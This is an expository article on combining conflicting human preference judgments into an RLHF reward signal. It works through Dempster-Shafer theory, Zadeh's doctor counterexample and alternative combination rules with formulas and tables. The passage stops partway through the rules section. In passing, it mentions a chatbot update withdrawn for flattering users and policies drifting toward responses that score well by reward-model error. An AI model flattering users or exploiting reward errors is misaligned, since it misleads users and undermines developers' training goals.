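# Combining conflicting human judgments into a reward signal without false consensus

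## How human judgments become a reward, and how conflict can be represented

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mainly large language models, on people's judgments of what the models produce. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second model that predicts those comparisons and gives each response a score. The language model then learns to write responses that score well. People often disagree about which response is better, but each response gets only one score, so the training procedure has to combine their judgments into a single number.

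Statisticians and engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, when they combined reports from physicians, sensors and expert panels. One approach, the theory of evidence, goes back to a 1967 paper by Arthur Dempster and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer. It represents both how far a source supports an answer and how far the source does not know, and it provides a rule for combining sources. In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh showed that when two sources contradict each other almost completely, this rule can give full support to an answer to which both gave very little support. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) surveys the rules that other researchers proposed in response. This work provides exact terms for describing what happens to annotators' disagreement in RLHF, which is otherwise hard to specify.

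### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It therefore tends to reproduce what the text contained, including harmful speech, and RLHF is one way developers change that. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the method into four steps. Annotators, the people who compare or rate responses, rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If more than one annotator judged the same output, the developers aggregate the judgments, for instance by majority rule. They then use the result to build a reward model, which can score any response, including ones no annotator saw. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

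Suppose a user asks for help answering an insulting email from a colleague. Response A is a firm reply and response B is a conciliatory one. Some annotators will choose A and others B, and neither group is necessarily careless. The reward model must still give each response a score.

Most reward models get from choices to scores through an assumption that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a paper on autonomous vehicles, applies it to pairs of driving trajectories, adding up the reward over the steps of each one. For language models the same formula compares whole responses to a prompt $x$:

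$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, the probability is 0.5. It rises to 0.6 when A's score is about 0.4 higher than B's, to 0.9 when it is 2.2 higher, and to 0.99 when it is 4.6 higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

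To fit the scores, developers start from a dataset of comparisons and write $c = 1$ where the annotator chose A and $c = 0$ where the annotator chose B. They then adjust the reward model's parameters to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$-\big[\,c \log P(A \succ B \mid x) + (1-c)\log\big(1 - P(A \succ B \mid x)\big)\big]$$

If the annotator chose A and the reward model gave that choice a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Fitting the model reduces this loss, so it moves the predicted probabilities towards the choices in the data.

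The last step concerns the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Simply maximising the score would be risky, because the reward model is a fitted approximation and a policy can drift towards odd responses that score well by mistake. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage began. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives the standard objective, which in the present notation is

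$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $y$ a response drawn from the policy. The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference model's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference model's, averaged over the responses the policy produces. If the reference model writes the firm and the conciliatory email equally often, a policy that writes the firm one nine times in ten has a divergence of about 0.37, and a policy that always writes it has one of 0.69. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises each unit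 of divergence. As Fan notes, the objective keeps the same form when the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness instead of human preferences, and many practical algorithms optimise only an approximation to it.

Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Coyne extends nearly all of the analysis of RLHF to DPO, since both use the same human judgments.

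Developers still use human comparisons, but now combine them with other sources of feedback. Anthropic engages crowd workers for "preference selection", according to the system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 5, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* a mixture of human feedback and AI feedback, in which a model does the judging. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it ran reinforcement learning "with reward signals from a variety of sources". One update used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a source, but OpenAI soon withdrew it for its flattery. The company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from the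 classical pipeline. For tasks that are hard to check, its developers replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself as judge, trained on rubric-guided data and "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs, each of which an evaluator can check separately. Comparisons are still useful. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human comparisons to train the model that writes the rubrics, so the annotators' choices enter one stage earlier. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had practising lawyers use both methods to assess legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' comparisons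 recovered the intended order far better than their rubric scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150, and took less than half the time. The gap was much smaller for single judgments, where one comparison matched the intended order about 67% of the time and rubric scoring 54%. Much of the comparisons' advantage therefore appeared only after aggregation, which is the step where disagreement can disappear. Rubrics don't avoid this problem either, because people can disagree about which criteria to include.

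### Three forms of false consensus

False consensus occurs when a combined result shows agreement that the annotators do not have. This is narrower than losing information, which every summary does, and a summary of divided opinion can be short without being dishonest. False consensus takes three forms, each of which can occur without the others.

The most dramatic form of false consensus is strong support for an answer that hardly anyone favours, as in Zadeh's case. In the email example, imagine a response C that changes the subject. Almost no annotator would pick it over both A and B, yet the combination ranks it first with high confidence. This differs from ordinary compromise, where a response that everyone finds tolerable may well be the right one to give to a divided public. Recording that response as tolerable would be accurate, unless the record also showed that people wanted it.

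A split recorded as shared indifference is much harder to notice, because nothing in the result looks strange. Suppose fifty annotators strongly prefer the firm email and fifty strongly prefer the conciliatory one, while another hundred, judging a different pair, have no preference and click at random. Votes on each pair divide about evenly, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives each pair a score difference of about zero. But the policy can write either response in the second pair without anyone minding, while in the first pair, half the annotators would have rejected whichever response it writes.

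The remaining form is a narrow majority recorded as near unanimity, which can result from a seemingly minor decision. Coyne observes that when several annotators judge one pair, developers can pass on either a binary measure, the winning side, or a scalar one, such as the percentage who chose it. Suppose 60% of a population prefers A, and each comparison goes to a randomly drawn panel that returns only its majority verdict. A panel of five returns A about 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. A reward model fitted to the larger panels' verdicts would learn to predict A with near certainty, although 40% of people disagree, and adding annotators to each panel would make the exaggeration worse. The 98% figure is fair as an estimate of which side has the majority, but badly wrong as an estimate of how many people prefer A.

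### Support, opposition and not knowing

The disagreements discussed so far are between annotators who are sure of their judgments. Annotators can also be unsure, and an ordinary probability cannot easily show why. Sentz and Ferson give the example of a system failure that any of three components might have caused. An expert on the first component gives it a probability of 0.3 and knows nothing about the other two. Probabilities must sum to one, and the traditional principle of insufficient reason treats alternatives as equally likely when nothing distinguishes them. Each of the other components therefore gets 0.35, a precise figure that reflects no knowledge of either. Sentz and Ferson also question whether a probability of 0.3 that the first component caused the failure should imply a probability of 0.7 that it did not, because having some reason to blame a component does not give the expert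 more than twice as much reason to clear it.

The theory of evidence removes the obligation to divide everything up. It starts from a frame, the set of mutually exclusive possible answers to the question. (The literature's full term is "frame of discernment".) For a comparison of two responses, the frame can be {A is better, B is better}. A mass function $m$ then distributes a total weight of one over sets of answers, where a probability would distribute it over the answers singly:

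$$m(\varnothing) = 0, \qquad \sum_{S \subseteq \Theta} m(S) = 1$$

$\Theta$ is the frame and $\varnothing$ is the empty set, which has zero mass because one of the answers must be right. The mass on a set $S$ is the share of the evidence that supports $S$ but does not support any smaller set within it. Mass on the whole frame therefore favours no answer and measures ignorance.

Two further quantities follow from the masses. The belief in a set adds up all the mass that implies it, and the plausibility adds up all the mass that does not rule it out:

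$$\mathrm{Bel}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T), \qquad \mathrm{Pl}(S) = \sum_{T \cap S \neq \varnothing} m(T)$$

Plausibility is also one minus the belief in the opposite answer. Belief never exceeds plausibility, and Sentz and Ferson treat them as lower and upper bounds on the probability. When the two are equal, the theory reduces to ordinary probability.

An annotator judging the two emails might put 0.6 on "A is better" and 0.4 on the whole frame because she likes the wording of the firm reply but has never worked in an office like the user's and cannot tell how firmness would be received there. A colleague who knows such offices well and sees considerations on both sides might instead give A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4.

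| | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6 on A, 0.4 on the whole frame** | | | |
| A is better | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B is better | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Either (the whole frame) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Probability of 60–40** | | | |
| A is better | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B is better | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Either (the whole frame) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first annotator and her colleague both give A a belief of 0.6, but he assigns the remaining 0.4 to B, while she leaves it undecided. She would assign it to B if she learned that firm replies backfire in that office, and to A if she learned that they work. Her evidence is compatible with any probability for A between 0.6 and 1, while his fixes it at 0.6. If she had to give a single probability, the principle of insufficient reason would split the undecided 0.4 equally, giving 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B rather than 0.6 and 0.4.

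An ordinary comparison records neither annotator's view. If each picks the response with more support, both click A, and the loss receives $c = 1$ twice. A hundred annotators with the first one's view would also all click A, so the data would look unanimous even though each had left 0.4 of the weight undecided. To use mass functions, a developer would have to ask annotators for more than a click or estimate the masses in some other way. The notation also assumes that a preference between two emails is evidence about something, which is open to question.

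Ignorance also differs from indifference. An annotator who has looked carefully and found the responses equally good has made a definite judgment, but a two-answer frame cannot represent it. Adding "equally good" as a third answer solves this. Three groups of a hundred annotators can then be distinguished even though all three produce about the same number of clicks for A, assuming that annotators without a preference click at random. Each group's masses are the average of its members' masses.

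| The hundred annotators | Average mass | Belief in A | Plausibility of A | Clicks for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All find the two equally good | 1 on "equally good" | 0 | 0 | About half |
| None can tell | 1 on the whole frame | 0 | 1 | About half |
| Fifty are sure of A, fifty of B | 0.5 on A, 0.5 on B | 0.5 | 0.5 | Half |

A score difference of zero fits every row. Belief and plausibility differ between the rows, so using them avoids recording a split in judgments as indifference.

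Putting mass on sets can also show that two people disagree less than their clicks suggest. Suppose the frame consists of three responses, A, B and C, and annotators judge which is best. One annotator rules out C but cannot choose between A and B, so she puts all her mass on {A, B}. Another rules out A and puts all his mass on {B, C}. Sentz and Ferson call such evidence consistent because at least one answer, here B, is common to all the sets. If the interface accepts only a single favourite, the first annotator may click A and the second C. The recorded judgments are then what Sentz and Ferson call disjoint evidence, with no answer in common, but this conflict comes from the form of the question.

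Real conflict between people, however, is harder to represent than ignorance. The last row of the table above averages a hundred mass functions, and the result is identical to the mass function of one person who has equally good reasons on both sides and no remaining doubt. Anyone who sees only the average cannot tell a divided crowd from a hundred people who are each torn. The separate mass functions contain this difference, but whether the combined result reflects it depends on the combination rule.

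## Dempster's rule and Zadeh's counterexample

To combine two mass functions by Dempster's rule, an analyst pairs every set that has mass from one source with every set that has mass from the other. For each pair she multiplies the two masses and assigns the product to whatever answers the sets have in common. If one annotator supports {A, B} and another supports {B, C}, their product goes to B. Where two sets have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict, and all such products together make up the conflict mass, κ. The analyst discards κ and divides what remains by 1 − κ, so that the masses sum to one again. For any non-empty set $S$ the result is

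$$(m_1 \oplus m_2)(S) = \frac{1}{1-\kappa}\sum_{X \cap Y = S} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y), \qquad \kappa = \sum_{X \cap Y = \varnothing} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y)$$

Take the annotator who put 0.6 on "A is better" and left 0.4 on the whole frame. Suppose another annotator puts 0.3 on "B is better" and leaves 0.7 on the frame. There are four products:

| | B is better (0.3) | Whole frame (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **A is better (0.6)** | 0.18, conflict | 0.42, to A |
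| **Whole frame (0.4)** | 0.12, to B | 0.28, to the whole frame |

Here κ is 0.18. Dividing the other three products by 0.82 gives about 0.51 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.34 for the whole frame, which seems a fair account of two hesitant people who lean opposite ways. If both put 0.6 on A instead, the combined mass on A would be 0.84, because the rule treats agreement between separate sources as extra evidence.

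The order in which sources are combined doesn't affect the result, and a source with all its mass on the whole frame changes nothing. The formula is undefined when κ is 1, because it then divides zero by zero. This can happen with only two annotators, if one is certain of A and the other is certain of B.

When every source puts its mass on single answers, as in Zadeh's example, Dempster's rule multiplies the probabilities and rescales the results. The same operation occurs when developers optimise a policy on an averaged reward.

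### Two doctors and a tumour

Zadeh, a computer scientist at Berkeley, first raised his objection in a 1979 memorandum, when the theory of evidence had few users. Shafer, in *MathTheoryofEvidence turns 40*, recalls that only one person besides Dempster and himself published a journal article on it in the 1970s. In August 1981, three papers at an AI conference in Vancouver recommended the theory for reasoning under uncertainty, and interest grew quickly. Zadeh then presented his doubts to AI researchers in AAAI's *AI Magazine*, where he reviewed Shafer's book in 1984 and published *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* in 1986.

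In his example, two doctors examine the same patient, who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first doctor assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, while the second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. In the table below, the rows are the first doctor's masses and the columns are the second's. Products in bold are agreements, and the rest are conflict.

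| | Meningitis (0) | Concussion (0.99) | Tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meningitis (0.99)** | **0** | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| **Concussion (0)** | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| **Tumour (0.01)** | 0 | 0.0099 | **0.0001** |

The conflict mass is 0.9801 + 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. The only remaining product is 0.0001 for the tumour, and dividing it by 1 − 0.9999 gives exactly 1. Both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely, but the combined result is that the patient certainly has one.

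The result does not depend on the value 0.01. The combined mass on the tumour would still be 1 if each doctor gave it one chance in a million, or if each gave it 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 to meningitis or concussion as before. In the last case κ is only 0.19 and the doctors do agree, but someone who sees only the combined mass function cannot distinguish this case from the others.

Likewise, if one annotator gave 0.99 to the firm email, another gave 0.99 to the conciliatory one, and both gave 0.01 to response C, which changes the subject, the rule would return C with certainty. Researchers still criticize the rule for this kind of false consensus. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) repeats the doctors' calculation and calls the outcome "dictatorial".

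The result is also very fragile. It depends on each doctor giving exactly zero to the other's diagnosis. Suppose that each moves a little mass there from the diagnosis he favours and keeps the tumour at 0.01:

| Mass on the other doctor's diagnosis | κ | Meningitis | Tumour | Concussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.9999 | 0.083 | 0.835 | 0.083 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | 0.332 | 0.336 | 0.332 |
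| 0.001 | 0.9979 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.476 |
| 0.01 | 0.9803 | 0.497 | 0.005 | 0.497 |

In the bottom row, each doctor gives 0.98 to his own diagnosis and 0.01 to each of the others. This small change in their judgments takes the tumour from certain to about a 1 in 200 chance, while the conflict mass barely changes. Dubois and Prade (1985), in *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions*, had already warned that a zero and a very small value can lead to very different results.

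This matters for anyone who estimates masses by counting. If an annotator picks a certain kind of response in none of 100 judgments, the natural estimate is zero, but the data are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The table shows that a difference smaller than that can greatly change the combined result.

### What the rescaling discards

*Evidence as Opinions of Experts* (Hummel and Landy, 1986) interprets the rule in a way that makes the lost information easy to see. It treats each source as a group of experts. Every expert lists the answers she considers possible, and the mass on a set is the share of the group whose list is exactly that set. The rule combines two groups by forming every possible two-person committee with one member from each. A committee's opinion is the set of answers on both members' lists.

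Zadeh's doctor who suspects meningitis then becomes a group of 100 experts, of whom 99 list only meningitis and one lists only a tumour. The other doctor becomes 99 experts who list only concussion and one who lists only a tumour. Pairing each expert in the first group with each in the second gives 10,000 committees. In 9,801 of them, one member lists meningitis and the other concussion. In another 198, one member lists a tumour and the other lists something else. Only one committee agrees, on a tumour. Rescaling removes the 9,999 deadlocked committees from the count, so a tumour becomes the verdict of all the remaining committees, although only one in 10,000 chose it.

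With masses of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, 98 committees agree on meningitis, 98 on concussion and one on a tumour. The result looks much more sensible, but it still rests on 197 committees, about 2% of the total, so a sensible-looking result doesn't show that the sources agreed.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes the rescaling as a sampling procedure. For a yes/no question, the procedure draws an opinion from each source at random according to its masses. If the two contradict each other, it discards both and draws again. Dempster's rule gives exactly the right probabilities in a world where the two sources cannot both have decisive evidence for opposite answers. With Zadeh's masses, the procedure would keep about one pair in 10,000, and at total conflict it would never end.

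Hummel and Landy call the normalisation "essentially irrelevant". They mean that an analyst can combine any number of sources without rescaling, let the conflict accumulate on the empty set, and rescale once at the end to get the same answer as rescaling at every step. This is algebraically correct, and it lets the analyst keep the record of conflict, 0.9999 on the empty set, until the final rescaling.

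An expert in their model may hold a full set of probabilities, but the combination uses only whether each probability is zero. They list as a limitation that the theory does not distinguish between an answer an expert finds likely and one she finds remotely possible. If each of Zadeh's doctors is a single expert instead of a group of 100, one doctor's list is {meningitis, tumour} and the other's is {concussion, tumour}. The only possible committee is then these two doctors, and it agrees on a tumour with no conflict. So the same medical opinions give a κ of 0.9999 or of 0, depending on whether 0.99 is the share of a group or one person's degree of confidence.

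Hummel and Landy also considered putting both groups of experts in one room. Of the 200 people, 99 would say meningitis, 99 concussion and two a tumour, and these proportions are the average of the two doctors' masses. They rejected this approach because it would break the link with Dempster's rule, though they conceded that it "might seem more desirable". A single group is a more natural model for annotators, because a developer collecting preferences has a crowd of people and no particular reason to pair them off and ignore the pairs that disagree.

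### Is the rule at fault, or the model?

Zadeh's premise is that sources which contradict each other badly enough should not be combined, so a rule that combines them anyway is invalid. In 1986 he and Anca Ralescu made this precise in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*. The paper uses a table with one row per individual and one column per source. Each entry is the set of answers that the source allows for that individual. Two sources are combinable only if some table matches both mass functions and has overlapping entries in every row. The doctors' judgments are not combinable, because "meningitis" does not overlap with anything the other doctor supports.

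The test excludes much more than extreme cases. If all the mass is on single answers, entries overlap only where they are identical, so two probability distributions pass only if they are the same. Zadeh and Ralescu give an example with two exclusive answers, where one source has masses of 2/3 and 1/3 and the other has 1/3 and 2/3. This ordinary disagreement fails the test. The doctors with masses of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 also fail, although nobody objects to the combined result there. The two hesitant annotators from the start of this section pass, because 0.6 of the rows can pair "A" with the whole frame and a different 0.3 can pair the whole frame with "B".

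Yen, in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replied that the conclusion depends on this particular table. He built another relational model, in which masses are conditional distributions, and argued that Zadeh's restriction does not affect the use of Dempster's rule in that model. If Yen is right, the test follows from one way of representing evidence, and the theory itself does not require it.

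In the 2005 conference paper *Shedding New Light on Zadeh's Criticism of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, Rolf Haenni replied that the fault lies in the model of the situation. The doctor who suspects meningitis assigns no mass to concussion or to the whole frame, so concussion has a plausibility of zero. On this reading, he has called concussion impossible, and his colleague has called meningitis impossible. Anyone who believes both doctors must conclude that the patient has a tumour, even though each thought it unlikely.

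Ordinary probability theory supports this defence. Suppose a blood test never comes back positive in concussion patients and a scan never comes back positive in meningitis patients. If both are positive, only a tumour could have produced the two results, even if each result is rare in tumour patients. Tammet and colleagues explain that, for yes/no questions, multiplying and rescaling is correct when both reports are well calibrated, start from the same even prior and rest on evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. Under the corresponding assumptions for three diseases, a Bayesian would reach Zadeh's absurd result too.

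The weak point is how much one has to trust the doctors. A standard way to express doubt about a source is to move a fraction of its mass to the whole frame. If the analyst allows one chance in a hundred that each doctor's report is worthless, Dempster's rule gives the tumour a mass of about 0.015, with 0.49 each for meningitis and concussion. If she allows one chance in 10,000, the tumour gets 0.34 and the others 0.33 each. She must be more than 99.99% sure of both doctors before the tumour is clearly the best answer. Hardly anyone trusts a doctor that much, and the complete contradiction between these two is a reason to trust them less.

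Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, agrees with Haenni but says more about when the defence applies. He distinguishes three situations. If both doctors are reliable and their evidence is independent, the tumour is the correct conclusion, and anyone who finds it strange has misunderstood the inputs. If the doctors are only partly reliable, nobody should simply accept the result. In the third situation, the doctors are competent, but someone has translated their opinions into numbers badly.

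For this last situation, Daniel supplies numbers that the doctors might have meant. The doctor who suspects concussion assigns it 0.89, assigns 0.01 to a tumour and leaves 0.10 on the whole frame. The other doctor assigns 0.80 to meningitis, 0.01 to a tumour and 0.05 to the pair {meningitis, tumour}, and leaves 0.14 on the whole frame. The conflict mass is still high, at about 0.77, but admitting a little ignorance is enough to remove the paradox. Dempster's rule now returns 0.550 for concussion, 0.353 for meningitis and 0.013 for a tumour, with the rest on larger sets.

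Daniel then concedes that sources in real applications are often only partially reliable and partially independent, and he advises against using Dempster's rule in those cases when the sources conflict strongly. He suggests using one of the replacement rules or an explicit model of reliability instead. Zadeh's defenders and critics can agree on this advice even if they disagree about whether the rule is wrong or people misuse it.

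Albena Tchamova and Jean Dezert reject the defence in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*. They object to reading a zero as an absolute exclusion. They argue that a source knows only part of the facts, so its zero means "impossible as far as this source can tell", and other evidence should be able to overturn it. Under Dempster's rule, once one source gives an answer zero plausibility, the combined plausibility is zero whatever the other sources report.

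They also constructed a case in which the degree of conflict does not affect the result. In terms of the emails, one annotator puts 0.7 on the firm reply and 0.3 on {firm, conciliatory}, which excludes response C. Another puts 0.8 on C, 0.1 on {firm, conciliatory} and 0.1 on the whole frame. The conflict mass is 0.8, and after rescaling the result is 0.7 on the firm reply and 0.3 on {firm, conciliatory}, which is exactly the first annotator's opinion. The result is the same if the mass on C is only 0.05 and the difference goes to the second annotator's other two sets.

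Haenni's argument also applies here, since the second annotator gave no evidence for choosing between the firm and conciliatory replies, and C was already excluded. But it applies only if the exclusion is based on knowledge. An annotator who would never choose to change the subject has expressed a preference, which the rule treats as a veto. She has not discovered that changing the subject is impossible, or even that it is a bad reply for other people. Tchamova and Dezert therefore have the stronger case whenever the sources are people stating what they like.

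### Whether the evidence is independent

Dempster's rule also requires, in Shafer's words, "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Critics complained that he offered only intuition, not a test, for deciding whether bodies of evidence are distinct. Shafer replied that Bayesian conditioning needs the same kind of judgment, because an analyst cannot use the mathematics itself to determine whether it fits her problem.

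Daniel shows how easily people misjudge whether evidence is independent. Two identical X-rays from one session are not independent evidence, while an X-ray and a laboratory test may be. Sensors can take measurements without influencing one another and still measure the same thing, in which case five positive readings count as only one piece of evidence. The analyst also cannot determine independence from the numbers. Daniel imagines three people working out the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910, one from a forecast, one from a postcard and one from a newspaper photograph. Their evidence is equally independent whether they all conclude that it was sunny or all disagree.

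Annotators who read the same two emails are much like the sensors. Suppose ten of them each give the firm reply a probability of 0.6. Dempster's rule combines these into about 0.98. That higher confidence would be justified if each annotator had a separate reason. But if all ten were responding to the same polite opening sentence, the rule counts one modest reason ten times and overstates agreement, even without dramatic conflict between the annotators. For highly dependent sources, Daniel recommends some form of averaging, which would leave the ten at 0.6.

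### The circuit experiment

Dezert, Tchamova and Deqiang Han tried to settle the dispute with a physical experiment. *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example* describes a 6-volt battery that feeds two sub-circuits connected to the same three light-emitting diodes. Each sub-circuit represents one doctor, and the share of its current through each diode represents the mass that doctor assigns to a diagnosis. They used a milder version of the example, with 0.90 and 0.10 in place of 0.99 and 0.01, but Dempster's rule still makes the tumour diagnosis certain.

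With only the first sub-circuit on, about 32.5 milliamperes flow through diode A, none through B and 3.6 through C. With only the second on, the currents through A and B are swapped. With both on, the currents are 32.5, 32.5 and 6.9, or shares of roughly 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Dezert and colleagues conclude that the experiment "clearly" invalidates Dempster's result and supports Zadeh's intuition. The combined currents come from the circuit simulator MicroSim, but a real circuit should behave similarly.

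The experiment shows that currents add, but not that evidence about a patient should combine the same way. Adding two sets of currents with equal totals and rescaling the result gives the average of the two sets of shares, so the circuit was bound to match averaging and not multiplication. Dezert and colleagues say they are leaving aside what the masses mean, but the dispute with Haenni and Daniel is about what they mean.

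The numbers also fit the stated question poorly. The frame is supposed to be which diode shines most brightly. With only the first sub-circuit on, diode A carries nine times the current of C and is certainly the brightest, so a source that knew this would assign 1 to A, not 0.9. Switching on the second sub-circuit changes the facts, because B becomes as bright as A. But the doctors are describing one patient, whose disease doesn't change when a second doctor gives an opinion.

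The circuit is a fair model of a different problem, where the sources are parts of a whole and the goal is to describe its makeup. If half of a group of annotators want the firm email and half want the conciliatory one, neither half has to be mistaken, and adding up their preferences describes the group correctly. Tammet and colleagues similarly find that averaging is exact when each report describes one of several alternative cases and the weights are the probabilities of those cases, but that it understates the support when the reports are independent evidence about the same case. A developer choosing between multiplication and averaging therefore has to decide first whether the annotators are giving evidence about the same fact or expressing different preferences.

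## Other combination rules, worked on the same example

Most of the rules that researchers have proposed in place of Dempster's begin with the same multiplication. For two sources, the products before rescaling are

$$m_\cap(S) = \sum_{X \cap Y = S} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y)$$

and the part that falls on the empty set, $m_\cap(\varnothing)$, is the conflict mass κ. In Zadeh's example this leaves 0.0001 on the tumour and 0.9999 in conflict, mostly from meningitis against concussion. Dempster's rule discards the conflict, while the replacements put it somewhere.

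Where the conflicting mass should go depends on why the sources disagree. Martin (2019), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, sorts the rules by the explanation they assume: the true answer may be missing from the frame, a source may be ignorant or unreliable, or the sources may share evidence. He advises analysts to work out which assumptions fit their application and choose the rule accordingly, since no rule is best everywhere. These explanations all treat conflict as a defect in the evidence. They leave out the most likely reason for annotators to split over a firm and a conciliatory email, which is that people want different things.

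### Leaving the conflict on the empty set or the frame

Philippe Smets simply left out the rescaling:

$$m_{\mathrm{Smets}}(S) = m_\cap(S), \qquad m_{\mathrm{Smets}}(\varnothing) = \kappa$$

The doctors' combined result is then 0.9999 on the empty set and 0.0001 on the tumour. Smets took mass on the empty set as a sign that the frame might be incomplete, and that the patient could have a fourth disease. This explanation sometimes suits annotators too, because people who reject each other's favourite reply may all prefer one the model never offered. *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Pichon and Denœux, 2010) justifies the rule differently, from the principle that one should adopt the least informative mass function compatible with what one knows.

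The warning disappears when the masses are converted to probabilities for a decision. Smets did this by dividing the mass on each set equally among its members and then dividing by 1 − κ. For the tumour this gives 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, so the absurd diagnosis is certain again. Martin observes that the procedure ends up hiding the conflict, and he advises against the rule where κ is high. A developer who needs one score per response would face the same problem.

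Ron Yager assumed instead that sources in conflict are not reliable enough to support any answer. He therefore counted the conflict as ignorance:

$$m_{\mathrm{Yager}}(\Theta) = m_\cap(\Theta) + \kappa, \qquad m_{\mathrm{Yager}}(S) = m_\cap(S) \ \text{ for other non-empty } S$$

Combining the doctors' judgments now gives 0.9999 to the whole frame and 0.0001 to the tumour. Sentz and Ferson call this "epistemologically honest", because the rule does not alter the evidence by rescaling it. They also point out that the belief in a tumour is far below the 0.01 that each doctor gave it, which some may find just as strange as certainty.

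Yager's result shows that something is wrong, but not what. The doctors disagreed about meningitis and concussion and agreed that a tumour was unlikely, yet mass on the whole frame does not distinguish between the three diseases. The tumour even ranks slightly higher than the others, with a belief of 0.0001 and a plausibility of 1, against 0 and 0.9999 for each of them.

Yager's and Dempster's rules are special cases of a more general rule that Toshiyuki Inagaki published in 1991. It multiplies the unscaled mass of every set except the frame by $1 + k\kappa$, where the analyst chooses $k$. With $k = 0$ this is Yager's rule, and the tumour has a mass of 0.0001. With $k = 5{,}000$ the mass is 0.5, and with $k = 10{,}000$ the rule is the same as Dempster's and the mass is 1. Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified procedure for choosing $k$, so the analyst can give the tumour any mass from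 0.0001 to 1 using the same two opinions.

### Recording which answers are in dispute

Dubois and Prade made a more specific assumption. If two sources' sets overlap, both sources are right and the answer lies in the overlap. If the sets do not overlap, one source is right, so the answer lies in one set or the other:

$$m_{\mathrm{DP}}(S) = m_\cap(S) + \sum_{\substack{X \cup Y = S \\ X \cap Y = \varnothing}} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y)$$

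The largest product, 0.9801, now goes to {meningitis, concussion}. The two products of 0.0099 go to {meningitis, tumour} and {concussion, tumour}, and the tumour alone keeps 0.0001. Meningitis and concussion each have a plausibility of 0.99, while the tumour has only 0.0199. This describes the doctors' opinions much better than Yager's result does.

But mass on a pair shows only which answers are in question, not whether anyone disagreed about them. Suppose two other doctors agree that the patient has either meningitis or concussion, but neither can tell which. Each puts 0.99 on the pair and 0.01 on a tumour. Dubois and Prade's rule again gives {meningitis, concussion} exactly 0.9801, and only the remaining 2% is distributed differently. In the same way, mass on {firm, conciliatory} could come from annotators who strongly disagree or from annotators who all find the choice difficult.

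Converting the result to probabilities loses even more. If an analyst splits the mass on each pair equally between its members, meningitis and concussion get 0.495 each and the tumour gets 0.01, which is the average of the two doctors' masses. This split gives the average for any two sources that put all their mass on single answers. A developer who used Dubois and Prade's rule for such annotators and then converted the result this way to get one number per response could get the same numbers with much less work by averaging the annotators' masses directly.

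The disjunctive rule, also from Dubois and Prade, assumes only that at least one source is reliable. It therefore takes the union of every pair of sets, even where they overlap:

$$m_\cup(S) = \sum_{X \cup Y = S} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y)$$

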